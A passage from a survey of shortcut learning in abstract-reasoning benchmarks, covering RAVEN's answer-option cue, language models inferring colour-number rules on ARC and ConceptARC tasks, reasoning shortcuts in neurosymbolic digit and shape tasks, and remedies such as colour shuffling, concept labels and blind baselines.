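SCL's results show that a model trained on a flawed dataset does not always learn the shortcut. SCL puts each of the eight options into the gap and scores each completed matrix separately, so it never compares the options, as the vote requires. When the matrix is hidden, SCL processes only a single panel at a time, which doesn't indicate whether that panel is correct. Its architecture rules out the shortcut, much as a convolutional network's architecture prevents it from telling stars from moons by location. CoPINet, by contrast, subtracts what the options have in common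 from each of them, which makes the common values easy to detect.

Benny and colleagues tested the effect of this comparison step by removing it from CoPINet, whose accuracy on RAVEN fell from 91.4% to 18.4%. They also added a similar step to their own network, MRNet, which normally scores options one at a time. This raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 96.6% on RAVEN, but only from 86.8% to 88.4% on RAVEN-FAIR. MRNet could already solve most of the puzzles without comparing options, but it apparently also used the shortcut when the step was added.

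The before-and-after comparison has a complication, because balanced options are easier for a model that reasons. Suppose a solver scores the options one at a time and knows the rules for only some of the three attributes. It eliminates every option with a wrong value for those attributes and guesses among the rest. For the two sets of options in the pentagon example, its expected scores are:

| Attributes with a known rule | One change per option | Balanced options |
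|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| One | 18% | 25% |
| Two | 31% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

The new options also made the intended inference easier, which may be why WReN and SCL did better on the balanced version. CoPINet dropped 45 points, but it had probably gained more than that from the vote, since the easier inference would have offset part of the loss.

### What a high score on balanced options can hide

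A tied vote removes one way to score well without using the intended rules, but a high-scoring model may still be using another. As the table above shows, a solver can answer half of the puzzles correctly while ignoring one of the three attributes that distinguish the options.

Wu and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by leaving one pairing of attribute and rule, such as progressions in size, out of the training data and testing models on puzzles that contained it. They did this for nine pairings. SCL averaged 90.0% on the new pairings, about two points below its score on familiar ones, while CoPINet averaged 34.7%. SCL evidently learned what a progression is from some attributes and recognised it in another, which a good score on ordinary balanced puzzles would not have shown.

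In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) ran a harder test by removing every training puzzle that contained a progression in any attribute. A transformer that read the panels as text scored 92.6% on familiar rules but 47.0% on progressions. In puzzles with a single shape per panel, it correctly predicted 96.9% of the items in the missing panel's description but chose the right option only 45.3% of the time. Li explains that the options often differ in just one or two items, so a single mistake can lead the model to choose the wrong option.

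Li takes the results as a sign that the models memorise patterns instead of reasoning. The results are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a model could apply the other rules exactly as intended and still not know a rule it had never seen. But they do show that the 92.6% measures skill with the rules in the training data, and is little evidence of an ability to discover a new one.

Language models may also have seen I-RAVEN's test puzzles and solutions in training, because both are public. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses newly generated puzzles in text form, with ten panels per row and up to 1,000 values per attribute. The older model GPT-4 solved 76.6% of the puzzles with the widest range of values and the reasoning model o3-mini solved 80.6%, so the two look about equally good.

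Camposampiero and colleagues also measured how often each model correctly predicted the attributes that follow an arithmetic rule, such as the third value being the sum of the first two. o3-mini got 60.1% of these right and GPT-4 got 8.4%. GPT-4 could still choose the right panel in most puzzles because many attributes follow other rules, which can be enough to eliminate the wrong options. Readers could hardly tell from its overall score that it was missing one of the rules the puzzles were supposed to test.

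## Colours written as digits in grid puzzles

Puzzles without answer options avoid RAVEN's flaw, because the solver must produce an answer and has no options to compare. The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 and which is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle, or task, begins with a few demonstrations, pairs of coloured grids that show a pattern before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new test grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet wanted the rules to draw only on basic ideas that people share, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

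People see these grids as pictures, but language models usually receive them as rows of integers: 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow, 5 for grey, 6 for magenta, 7 for orange, 8 for cyan and 9 for brown. The numbers are arbitrary labels, but unlike colours they have an order and are odd or even, so a model can find patterns that don't exist in the picture.

### How a few demonstrations produce a number cue

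Suppose a task shows four shapes of equal size in a column, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. In this invented example, a rule about colour numbers fits both demonstrations:

| Grid | Shapes from top to bottom | Top and bottom shapes | Two lowest colour numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Blue (1), green (3), cyan (8), red (2) | Blue and red | Blue and red |
| Demonstration 2 | Green (3), orange (7), magenta (6), yellow (4) | Green and yellow | Green and yellow |
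| Test | Red (2), blue (1), cyan (8), green (3) | Red and green | Red and blue |

If the colours are random, the top and bottom shapes have the two lowest numbers in one grid out of six, so this would happen in both demonstrations in only one task out of 36. However, a solver can also consider the two highest numbers, the odd numbers and many other patterns, each of which could also fit by chance.

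Simpler coincidences are much more common. Many rules treat two colours differently, for example when one colour spreads over another. One of the two must have the higher number. If m demonstrations each use a random pair of colours, the probability that the same role gets the higher number every time is

2 × (1/2)^m

This is 50% for two demonstrations, 25% for three and 12.5% for four. If every demonstration uses the same two colours, it is certain.

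Balancing the whole dataset, as CLEVR did, would not remove this cue. The colour with the higher number could play each role equally often across hundreds of tasks. But a solver has to infer each rule from about two to four demonstrations, and within those the higher number still coincides with one role.

### Rules that sort by colour number

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for rules of this sort in the answers of three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style tasks that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues released in 2023. Its 480 tasks cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten sets of demonstrations per concept and three test grids per set.

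The models received the grids as numbers or as images, and in some conditions they could run Python code. They always had to return an output grid and a rule in plain language. An output counted as correct only if every cell was right and the grid was in the requested format. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three categories. A correct-intended rule captures the idea the task's designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but misses that idea, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

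In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Beger and colleagues quote four answers, shortened here:

| Solver | Rule | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Human participant | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
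| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule was to find each connected shape of non-zero numbers, sort the shapes from fewest cells to most, and remove the first two. If two shapes had the same number of cells, the one with the lower colour number went first. In the demonstrations, the two removed shapes happened to be the top and bottom objects. Gemini's output for the test grid was wrong.

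This rule is a clear case of a shortcut. It uses the colour number only to break ties between shapes of equal size, but recolouring two such shapes could change which one disappears, even if their positions stayed the same.

One rule from o3 depends more directly on colour numbers. In an "above and below" task, o3 looked for the largest non-zero number in the grid and let that colour overwrite the other colour in the cells above it. The designers meant the solver to notice which colour was out of place, and that colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations. This is the 50% case calculated above.

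Rules that treat colours as numbers can also produce the right output. In another task, the correct answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to list the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to be the middle colour in the test grid too. Anyone who checked only the output would have counted this as a success.

A model could state one of these rules and use another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that the model produced. With text input, it did in 98.1% of the cases they could assess for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. When the grid is wrong, a match is good evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because the intended rule would normally have produced the correct grid. A match is weaker evidence when the grid is correct, because the number rule and the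 intended rule may both produce that grid.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

With text input and no Python, o3 produced the correct grid in 77.1% of tasks, compared with 73% for people in Moskvichev and colleagues' study. The comparison of the three models' rules comes from a setting with Python, where o3 scored 75.6%. The last column below is calculated from the published breakdown and includes tasks where the model named the intended rule but got the grid wrong.

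| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Tasks with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 57% |
| Humans | 73% | 7.3% | Unknown |

o3 scored more than 20 points higher than Claude on correct grids, but the two were level on intended rules. Claude often stated the right rule but then failed to apply it, or returned its grid in the wrong format. Accepting other formats raises its grid score to 59.2%, which closes only a small part of the gap. The share of o3's correct grids that came with an unintended or incorrect rule was slightly higher without Python, at 31.6%.

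The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind 18.8% of people's correct grids, where participants gave no usable rule or were too vague. Excluding those grids raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7.3% to 8.9%. Even if all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26.1%, a point below o3's. The human share could therefore be higher than Claude's, but not higher than o3's or Gemini's. Nobody collected rules from people whose grids were wrong, so the overall rate at which people used the intended rules is unknown.

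A more serious problem is that the participants saw pictures, so they couldn't sort by colour number. People given rows of digits might use some of the same shortcuts, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested this. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are less prone to shortcuts when they have the same information. But the researchers' main argument is that a high score on the numeric version doesn't prove a model uses the abstractions ARC was meant to test, and the models' own rules are enough to support that without the comparison.

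The 27% also covers much more than colour numbers. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. Some of o3's rules were long procedures with no visible connection to the intended idea, and others treated each demonstration as a separate case. The 27% is therefore an upper limit on how often o3's correct answers depended on the digits, and the true share is probably much lower.

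Some of the unintended rules may be sound. In an "inside and outside" task, Gemini changed magenta cells to black if they touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers classified this rule as unintended because it relies on connections between neighbouring cells rather than containment. But having a route to the edge through empty cells is close to what "outside" means on a grid, and it's hard to think of a new test grid on which a person would call the rule a trick.

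As a group, however, the unintended rules did behave like shortcuts. They fit the demonstrations as well as the intended rules did, but came with a correct test grid less often. Calculated from the published breakdown, the rates for o3 with text input were 96% for intended rules and 55% for unintended ones. For Gemini, they were 95% and 54%. Part of the difference may reflect harder tasks. Unintended rules were especially common, for instance, in tasks about cleaning up a noisy pattern, where the solver has to reproduce a large grid without a mistake.

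Categorising the rules also involves judgement. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on 84.8% of them on average. Across three runs of 48 tasks, the models' individual answers varied more than the overall rates did. Each model's rule stayed in the same category across all three runs in only 54% to 56% of the tasks, so an individual example, such as Gemini's sorting rule, shows only what a model sometimes does.

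### The opposite pattern with images

With images instead of numbers as input, and with Python available, o3 produced the correct grid in 29.2% of tasks but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. The corresponding figures were 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini, and 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude. Counting correct grids overstates how often these models find the intended rule when the input is text, and understates it when the input is images.

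Many failures came from reading or drawing the grid. The models misjudged its size, put objects slightly out of place or gave colours the wrong numbers. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49.1% of o3's assessable answers. Python let the models analyse the image with computer-vision software, and without it o3 scored 5.6%. When o3 moved from text to images with Python, its score for correct grids fell by 46 points, but its score for intended rules fell by only about 17.

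Unintended rules were almost as common when the models received images, which contain no colour numbers, as when they received text. Averaged over the 16 concepts, 29.8% of the models' correct rules were unintended with text and 27.0% with images. This suggests that most unintended rules have causes other than the colour numbers. However, the comparison doesn't fully remove numbers from the task, because the models still had to write their answers as numbers, and they could use Python to turn an image into a numeric grid before looking for a rule.

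### Replacing the digits

A more direct test is to keep the text format and change the labels. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0, a question mark for 1 and an ampersand for 2. They gave both versions to GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, using the public evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The model attempted each set twice:

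| Tasks | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.5% | 13.5% |

Replacing the digits with symbols lowered the model's score by an average of 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, about a third of its score on the latter. Two runs in the same format never differed by more than four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops. Both versions encode the same pictures, so a solver that treated the labels as arbitrary should do equally well on both.

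Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the numeric format and may be using number shortcuts. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Replacing the digits with symbols removes the labels' order and size, but it also makes the input unfamiliar. A model trained on many grids of digits may read them more reliably than rows of punctuation. The public tasks have also been online for some time in their numeric form, so GPT-5.2 may have memorised some of them. Shuffling the digits would help separate these explanations, because the input would still be a grid of digits with a usable order, but the digits would no longer stand for their usual colours.

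While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, found separate evidence that models have learned those codes. The foundation's instructions to the model mentioned neither ARC nor colours, and the grids contained only integers, but the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and identified 6 as magenta, both correct. ARC Prize infers that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It believes this helps models solve the tasks, but can't tell how much, or whether developers included the material deliberately. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes this as a new form of contamination, in which a model benefits from familiarity with the kind of task even if it wasn't trained on the particular one.

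A model that knows the colour codes is not necessarily using a number shortcut. It could translate 3 into "green" and reason about green shapes, as a person would, and might then be less likely to sort them by number. But the translation would not help with symbols, which is another possible reason for GPT-5.2's lower scores.

### Shuffling the colours during training

Researchers who train their own ARC systems often shuffle the colours by picking a random reassignment, such as red to green and green to cyan, and applying it to every grid in a task. A rule such as "turn red shapes blue" then becomes a rule about two other colours, but the structure of the task stays the same. If black is left unchanged, the other nine colours can be reassigned in 9! = 362,880 ways.

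The benefit of colour shuffling comes from using many versions of a task, because a single shuffled version can contain a number cue just as easily as the original. The intended rule, with its colours renamed, fits every version. In a task with two colours, the rule "the higher number spreads over the lower" fits about half of the versions and is backwards for the rest. Colour shuffling therefore does for a single task roughly what balancing does for a dataset.

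In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) use shuffled colours along with rotated and mirrored grids. Their network treats each task as an image to transform. Before attempting a new task, it trains briefly on altered copies of that task's demonstrations. It learns a separate internal code for each colour and starts with no information that 3 is more than 2. A single network with 18 million parameters solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and a combination of networks solved 60.4%, about the same as the human average of 60.2%. So a system can do fairly well on ARC without being told that the colour labels have an order, although these results don't show how much the colour shuffling contributed.

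Shuffling colours can also test whether a classifier relies on them. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a classifier can use a pretrained network's internal representations to identify which of 794 ARC-style tasks an example belongs to. The researchers redrew the examples with the nine non-black colours permuted in both input and output, and concluded that the classification did not depend only on recognising particular colours. Identifying a task is much easier than solving it, so this result provides little evidence about the rules a solver would use.

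Earlier attempts to replace the number format aimed instead to make the tasks easier for language models. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes two of them. GPT-3 solved 20% of the ARC training tasks when the grids were translated into verbal descriptions, and GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easiest tasks when the encoding listed objects instead of cells. The models and tasks differ too much to compare these results, but object lists address a weakness that also appears in Beger and colleagues' data. The models' rules used words such as "cell", "row" and "value" more often than people's did, and words such as "object", "line" and "square" less often.

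### Scores of current systems

ARC scores have risen sharply since these experiments. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 91.25% of the hidden test tasks, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner, and that three other teams passed 85%. A score as high as the winner's limits how often the system could have used rules that fit the demonstrations but fail on the test grid. If its unintended rules failed there about 45% of the time, as o3's did, and it made no other errors, it could have used such rules on roughly a fifth of the tasks at most. This estimate is rough because o3's failure rate comes from a different and easier set of tasks.

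The newest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, still uses numbers for colours. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of colour numbers from 0 to 15 and has to discover a game's rules and goal by playing it. The best verified score was 0.51% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports December results in which Claude Fable 5.2 leads in that setup with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, or 100% with software that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

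A false rule that happens to fit the colour numbers is less likely to go unnoticed in a game than in a static task. An agent that suspects the higher-numbered colour always spreads can test this with another move, while a solver given two demonstrations cannot get a third. Zeng and colleagues build their system around such checks. The model writes the game's rules as a program, and the system compares the program's predictions with what happens and revises the program when they disagree. Still, the game scores measure how efficiently an agent completes the games, not which rules it relied on. GPT-5.2, which lost 14 points when symbols replaced the digits, is several versions older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so its result is weak evidence about how much current models depend on the numeric format.

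## Correct answers from misread digits and shapes

A language model given an ARC grid as numbers has every colour code right but may infer the wrong rule. A system can also have the right rule but apply it to a misread picture.

This problem affects neurosymbolic systems, which answer questions in two steps. First, a neural network assigns concepts to the image, such as "this is a 3". Then fixed rules supplied by the designers turn the concepts into an answer, for example by adding two digits. The training data usually contain only the final answers, because labelling every concept is expensive, so the network has to learn what each digit looks like from those answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system answers accurately and follows the rules but gets the concepts wrong.

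DeepProbLog, one of the best-known of these systems, shows how this can happen. It computes the probability of an answer y for an image x by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations c that lead to that answer:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over every c for which the rules give y

Suppose the image shows a 2 and a 3, and the correct answer is their sum, 5. The network gets full credit for reading the digits as 2 and 3, but also as 3 and 2, 4 and 1, or 5 and 0. Only the other training examples can rule out the wrong readings.

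### Four sums and three readings

In a small task called MNIST-Half, the training images show handwritten digits from 0 to 4, but only in four combinations: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. The same network reads both digits, so it reads a given digit the same way wherever it appears.

The first sum forces the network to read 0 correctly, and the second then does the same for 1. The other two sums leave a choice. If the network reads 2 as r, it has to read 3 as 5 − r and 4 as 6 − r. Its readings can only range from 0 to 4, so r can be 2, 3 or 4. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, list the same three possibilities:

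| | Intended reading | First misreading | Second misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Picture of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Picture of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer to 2+3 (in training) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer to 2+4 (in training) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer to 3+4 (new) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer to 2+2 (new) | 4 | 6 | 8 |

All three readings score 100% on the training data and on any held-out test with the same four sums. The misreadings fail on new sums such as 3+4. Adding 2+2=4 to the training data rules out both, because 2r = 4 only if r is 2.

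Making the digits equally common would not have had this effect. A misreading that fits 2+3=5 fits it however often the sum appears, so repeating sums does not rule it out. No mix of the four sums can make 2, 3 and 4 equally common anyway, because every 3 and every 4 comes with a 2. Adding 2+2=4 makes the digits less balanced, since the data then contain four 2s but only one 3 and one 4 if each sum appears once.

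Equal counts don't guarantee the right reading either, because it depends on which combinations of digits the data cover. Takemura and colleagues give the example of 0+3=3 and 1+2=3, in which each of the four digits appears once as an addend. Eight readings fit these sums, even if the network has to read the four digits as four different numbers. One of them swaps 1 and 2, and would give 4 as the answer to 1+1.

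### Counting the readings that fit

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) generalises this, defining a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as any other but doesn't match the true concepts. More data of the same kind therefore can't remove it.

To count the possible shortcuts, let g be the true concepts in an image, such as (2, 3), and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A reading α replaces the true concepts with the ones the network assigns. The number of readings that fit is

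N = Σ 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ]

The sum runs over all the readings the network could learn, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The intended reading always fits, so shortcuts exist whenever N is greater than 1. For MNIST-Half, N is 3. The formula depends only on whether a combination g occurs, not on how often. It assumes that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

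Four things affect the count: the rules, the training data, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and the network's architecture.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) shows that only two of the 19 possible sums of two digits, 0 and 18, come from just one ordered pair. A network can still learn every digit from addition if the data include every pair, because each digit c then also appears with itself, and x + x = 2c only when x = c. Having every pair doesn't help with the exclusive-or of two bits, because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets all four combinations right.

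Each new combination in the training data adds a condition that a reading has to meet, so it can only reduce the number of readings that fit or leave it unchanged. Adding 2+2=4 to the data removed the two misreadings in this way.

Designers can train a second network to redraw the image from the concepts the model reads in it, and add a penalty to the loss when the redrawn image is poor. The second network can't redraw the image well if two different digits have the same reading. This happens in both misreadings of MNIST-Half: in the first, 2 and 4 are both read as 3, and in the second, 1 and 3 are both read as 1. The penalty would not rule out a reading that only swaps 1 and 2.

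The argument from c + c = 2c depends on the network reading each digit separately. A network that reads the pair jointly could interpret a 2 differently depending on the digit next to it. Marconato and colleagues tested this on addition with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data. They trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. With joint reading, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models had learned a shortcut, as had 82.9% and 100% of the models from two other systems. None of the models that read the digits separately had learned one. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) accordingly uses complete digit addition as a shortcut-free reference task.

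### Digit and shape tasks in rsbench

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts. Before training a model, researchers can use an included tool to count the readings that fit a task. For a rule that checks whether three bits are all 1, six readings fit the complete data, one for each way to order the bits. For the exclusive-or of three bits, 24 fit. With only one training example, the count rises to 192 for the exclusive-or. For the all-1 rule, it rises to 48 if the example's answer is yes and 336 if it is no.

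The digit task MNAdd-EvenOdd uses all ten digits but never pairs an even digit with an odd one. The even pairs are 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8, and the odd pairs are 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9. Marconato and colleagues count 49 ways to read the digits that give the correct sums, but solving the equations gives 36, from six readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones. One of the 36 is the correct reading, which leaves the 35 shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues found with a logic solver. If every digit must have a different reading, only one shortcut remains. It reads every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even, so 4+8 becomes 9+3, which also equals 12.

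CLE4EVR applies the same idea to scenes in the style of CLEVR. The objects have ten possible shapes and ten possible colours, and a scene is positive if at least two objects share both colour and shape. When the training scenes leave out some combinations, a model can confuse colours and shapes, for instance by mistaking blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, if all colours and shapes appear in training, the only remaining shortcuts assign one object's attributes to another.

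The rule depends only on whether colours match, so a model that consistently reads red as blue and blue as red still gives the correct answer for every scene. Adding scenes cannot rule out this error, but colour labels or questions about a particular colour could.

The main experiments in the rsbench paper include Kand-Logic, another task with coloured shapes, but not CLE4EVR. Each item has several pictures of three shapes, and the answer is yes if the pictures share a pattern, such as three different colours in every picture. The rule treats colour and shape the same way, so a model could mistake one attribute for the other and still answer correctly.

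The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for the answers and the concepts. For each category, F1 combines how often the model is right when it chooses that category with the share of the category's true members it finds.

| System | EvenOdd: answers | EvenOdd: digits | Kand-Logic: answers | Kand-Logic: colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 87 | 25 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 77 | 35 |
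| Concept bottleneck model | 89 | 44 | 36 | 59 |
| Ordinary neural network | 57 | 7 | 72 | 33 |
| CLIP-based network | 62 | 4 | 99 | 32 |

DeepProbLog's scores on EvenOdd are the clearest case of a reasoning shortcut. It gets nearly all the sums right, but its digit score is no better than guessing among ten digits, and it uses only about half of the available digits. Logic Tensor Networks, which apply the rules in a logic that allows degrees of truth, read the digits just as badly but also get many sums wrong, so a shortcut explains only part of their result.

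The concept bottleneck model learns its own final step instead of using fixed rules. It had some help learning the concepts, including 100 labelled examples of four of the digits, which probably explains its higher concept scores. The last two networks have no explicit concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues used their internal activations to estimate what they had learned. This method adds noise, which makes the networks' low concept scores weaker evidence of misreading.

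A misread concept causes wrong answers when someone uses it with a different rule. In rsbench's rendered traffic scenes, the original rules require a vehicle to stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so a model can confuse the two and still answer correctly. The researchers then changed the rules to let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 80 to 62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72.

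### The colour confounds of CLEVR-Hans

*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduces CLEVR-Hans, a dataset that divides CLEVR-style images into classes, each with its own rule, and adds misleading correlations to the training images. For example, one class requires a large cube and a large cylinder, but the large cube is always grey in training. A model can learn to detect a large grey cube and then fail when the cube has another colour.

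A model misled by CLEVR-Hans can read every object correctly but wrongly treat the cube's grey colour as part of the rule. In a reasoning shortcut, the model applies the correct rule but misreads the input. Balancing works on the CLEVR-Hans problem because the cue is in the images. If the generator picks the cube's colour at random, as CLEVR does, grey no longer predicts the class. But randomising the colours in CLE4EVR would not stop a model from swapping the names of red and blue.

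When the images can't be changed, people can correct the model instead. The system in *Right for the Right Concept* explains its decisions in terms of objects and their attributes, so a person can tell it not to use colour for a particular class. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) is instead given the class rules, and it scores above 98% on every part of the three-class version of CLEVR-Hans and above 92% on the seven-class version. Its vision component had already learned to recognise objects from ordinary CLEVR scenes. Without that training, the fixed rules would have prevented the grey-cube shortcut, but the system could still have used reasoning shortcuts.

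### What the remedies cost and how well they work

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, and in principle it can take very few labels. Takemura and colleagues show that if N readings fit and there are r possible concepts, identifying the right reading takes at least log_r N labels, rounded up. For the eight readings of 0+3=3 and 1+2=3, the minimum is two. Knowing which images show a 0 leaves two readings, and also knowing which show a 1 leaves only the right one. MNIST-Half needs one label and EvenOdd needs two, but a driving task with 21 concepts needed all 21.

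Networks don't always learn what the labels imply. Marconato and colleagues added labels for 4 and 9 to EvenOdd, which should leave only the intended reading. They also tested AddMul, in which the system trains on the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, and predicts their sum, product or both. The table gives F1 scores for the digits. The Semantic Loss method penalises a network when its concepts and answers break the rules.

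| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| EvenOdd, with labels for two digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| EvenOdd, with labels and an entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| AddMul, sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AddMul, products only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| AddMul, sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

On EvenOdd, the labels alone barely helped two of the three systems. The labels helped much more when combined with an entropy term, which encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often. The entropy term needs no labels, but it assumes that the digits are about equally common. Without the labels, it helped only Logic Tensor Networks, which reached 53.9.

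Newer methods are designed to make better use of a few labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) assigns each image to the concept with the nearest prototype, a representative point in the network's internal space. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled example per concept to choose between readings that fit the answers equally well.

Training on two tasks gave the best results in the table without any digit labels. The sums in AddMul allow one misreading, in which 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 4. The products rule it out, because 0 × 2 would become 1 × 1. The products alone don't determine how to read a 2, since zero times anything is zero, but the sum 0 + 2 = 2 does. However, the second task has to remove the ambiguity that the first one leaves. This was also a very small problem, with only three pairs of digits.

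Adding more sums to a dataset has had mixed results. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, added sums to MNIST-Half and measured how accurately several systems read the digits 0 to 4. These systems included NeurASP, which uses a logic solver during training, and their own method, MatLP, which encodes the rules as a matrix.

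| System | Original four sums | With 0+2=2 | With 0+2=2, 0+3=3 and 0+4=4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two misreadings of MNIST-Half would produce the 41.1% figure, because zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images of these five digits. Adding the sum 0+2=2 leaves only the intended reading, which NeurASP then learned almost completely. MatLP needed two more sums, even though they were logically redundant.

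The three other systems hardly improved. Takemura and Inoue suggest that these systems tend to stay in a shortcut once they find one, because their training doesn't tie each output firmly to one digit. That can't fully explain DeepProbLog's 0.2%. Any reading that fits 0+0=0 gets the zeros right, and zeros make up 19% of the test images. DeepProbLog must therefore have failed to fit the training sums in this experiment, which is a different problem from a reasoning shortcut. It learned the digits almost perfectly from sums and products in Marconato and colleagues' experiment, so the failure may depend on its setup and training.

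The amount of work these remedies take also depends on where the data come from. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on dashcam photographs, for which people had to label 21 concepts, such as red lights and obstacles. Using those labels raised its concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for choosing the right driving action from 71.4 to 68.2. All three remedies take little work in a generated benchmark, because the program that generates it already has a label for every digit and can produce missing combinations or compute a second answer. But a benchmark that gives the model concept labels no longer tests whether the model can learn the concepts from the answers alone.

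## Auditing a finished benchmark and pruning its cues

Designers can balance a dataset against a cue only if they know about it. Johnson and colleagues suspected CLEVR's length cue only after a network trained on the questions alone beat chance. Researchers have since extended this kind of check into methods for finding unplanned cues in a finished benchmark and removing the questions that contain them. Most of this work uses questions about photographs and videos, but the methods apply equally to generated scenes.

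### Blind baselines with and without training

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers delete all but one part of the input from the training and test sets, then train a new model on the remaining part and test it. A score above chance means that this part predicts the answer. The test that hid RAVEN's matrices worked this way, leaving only the answer options.

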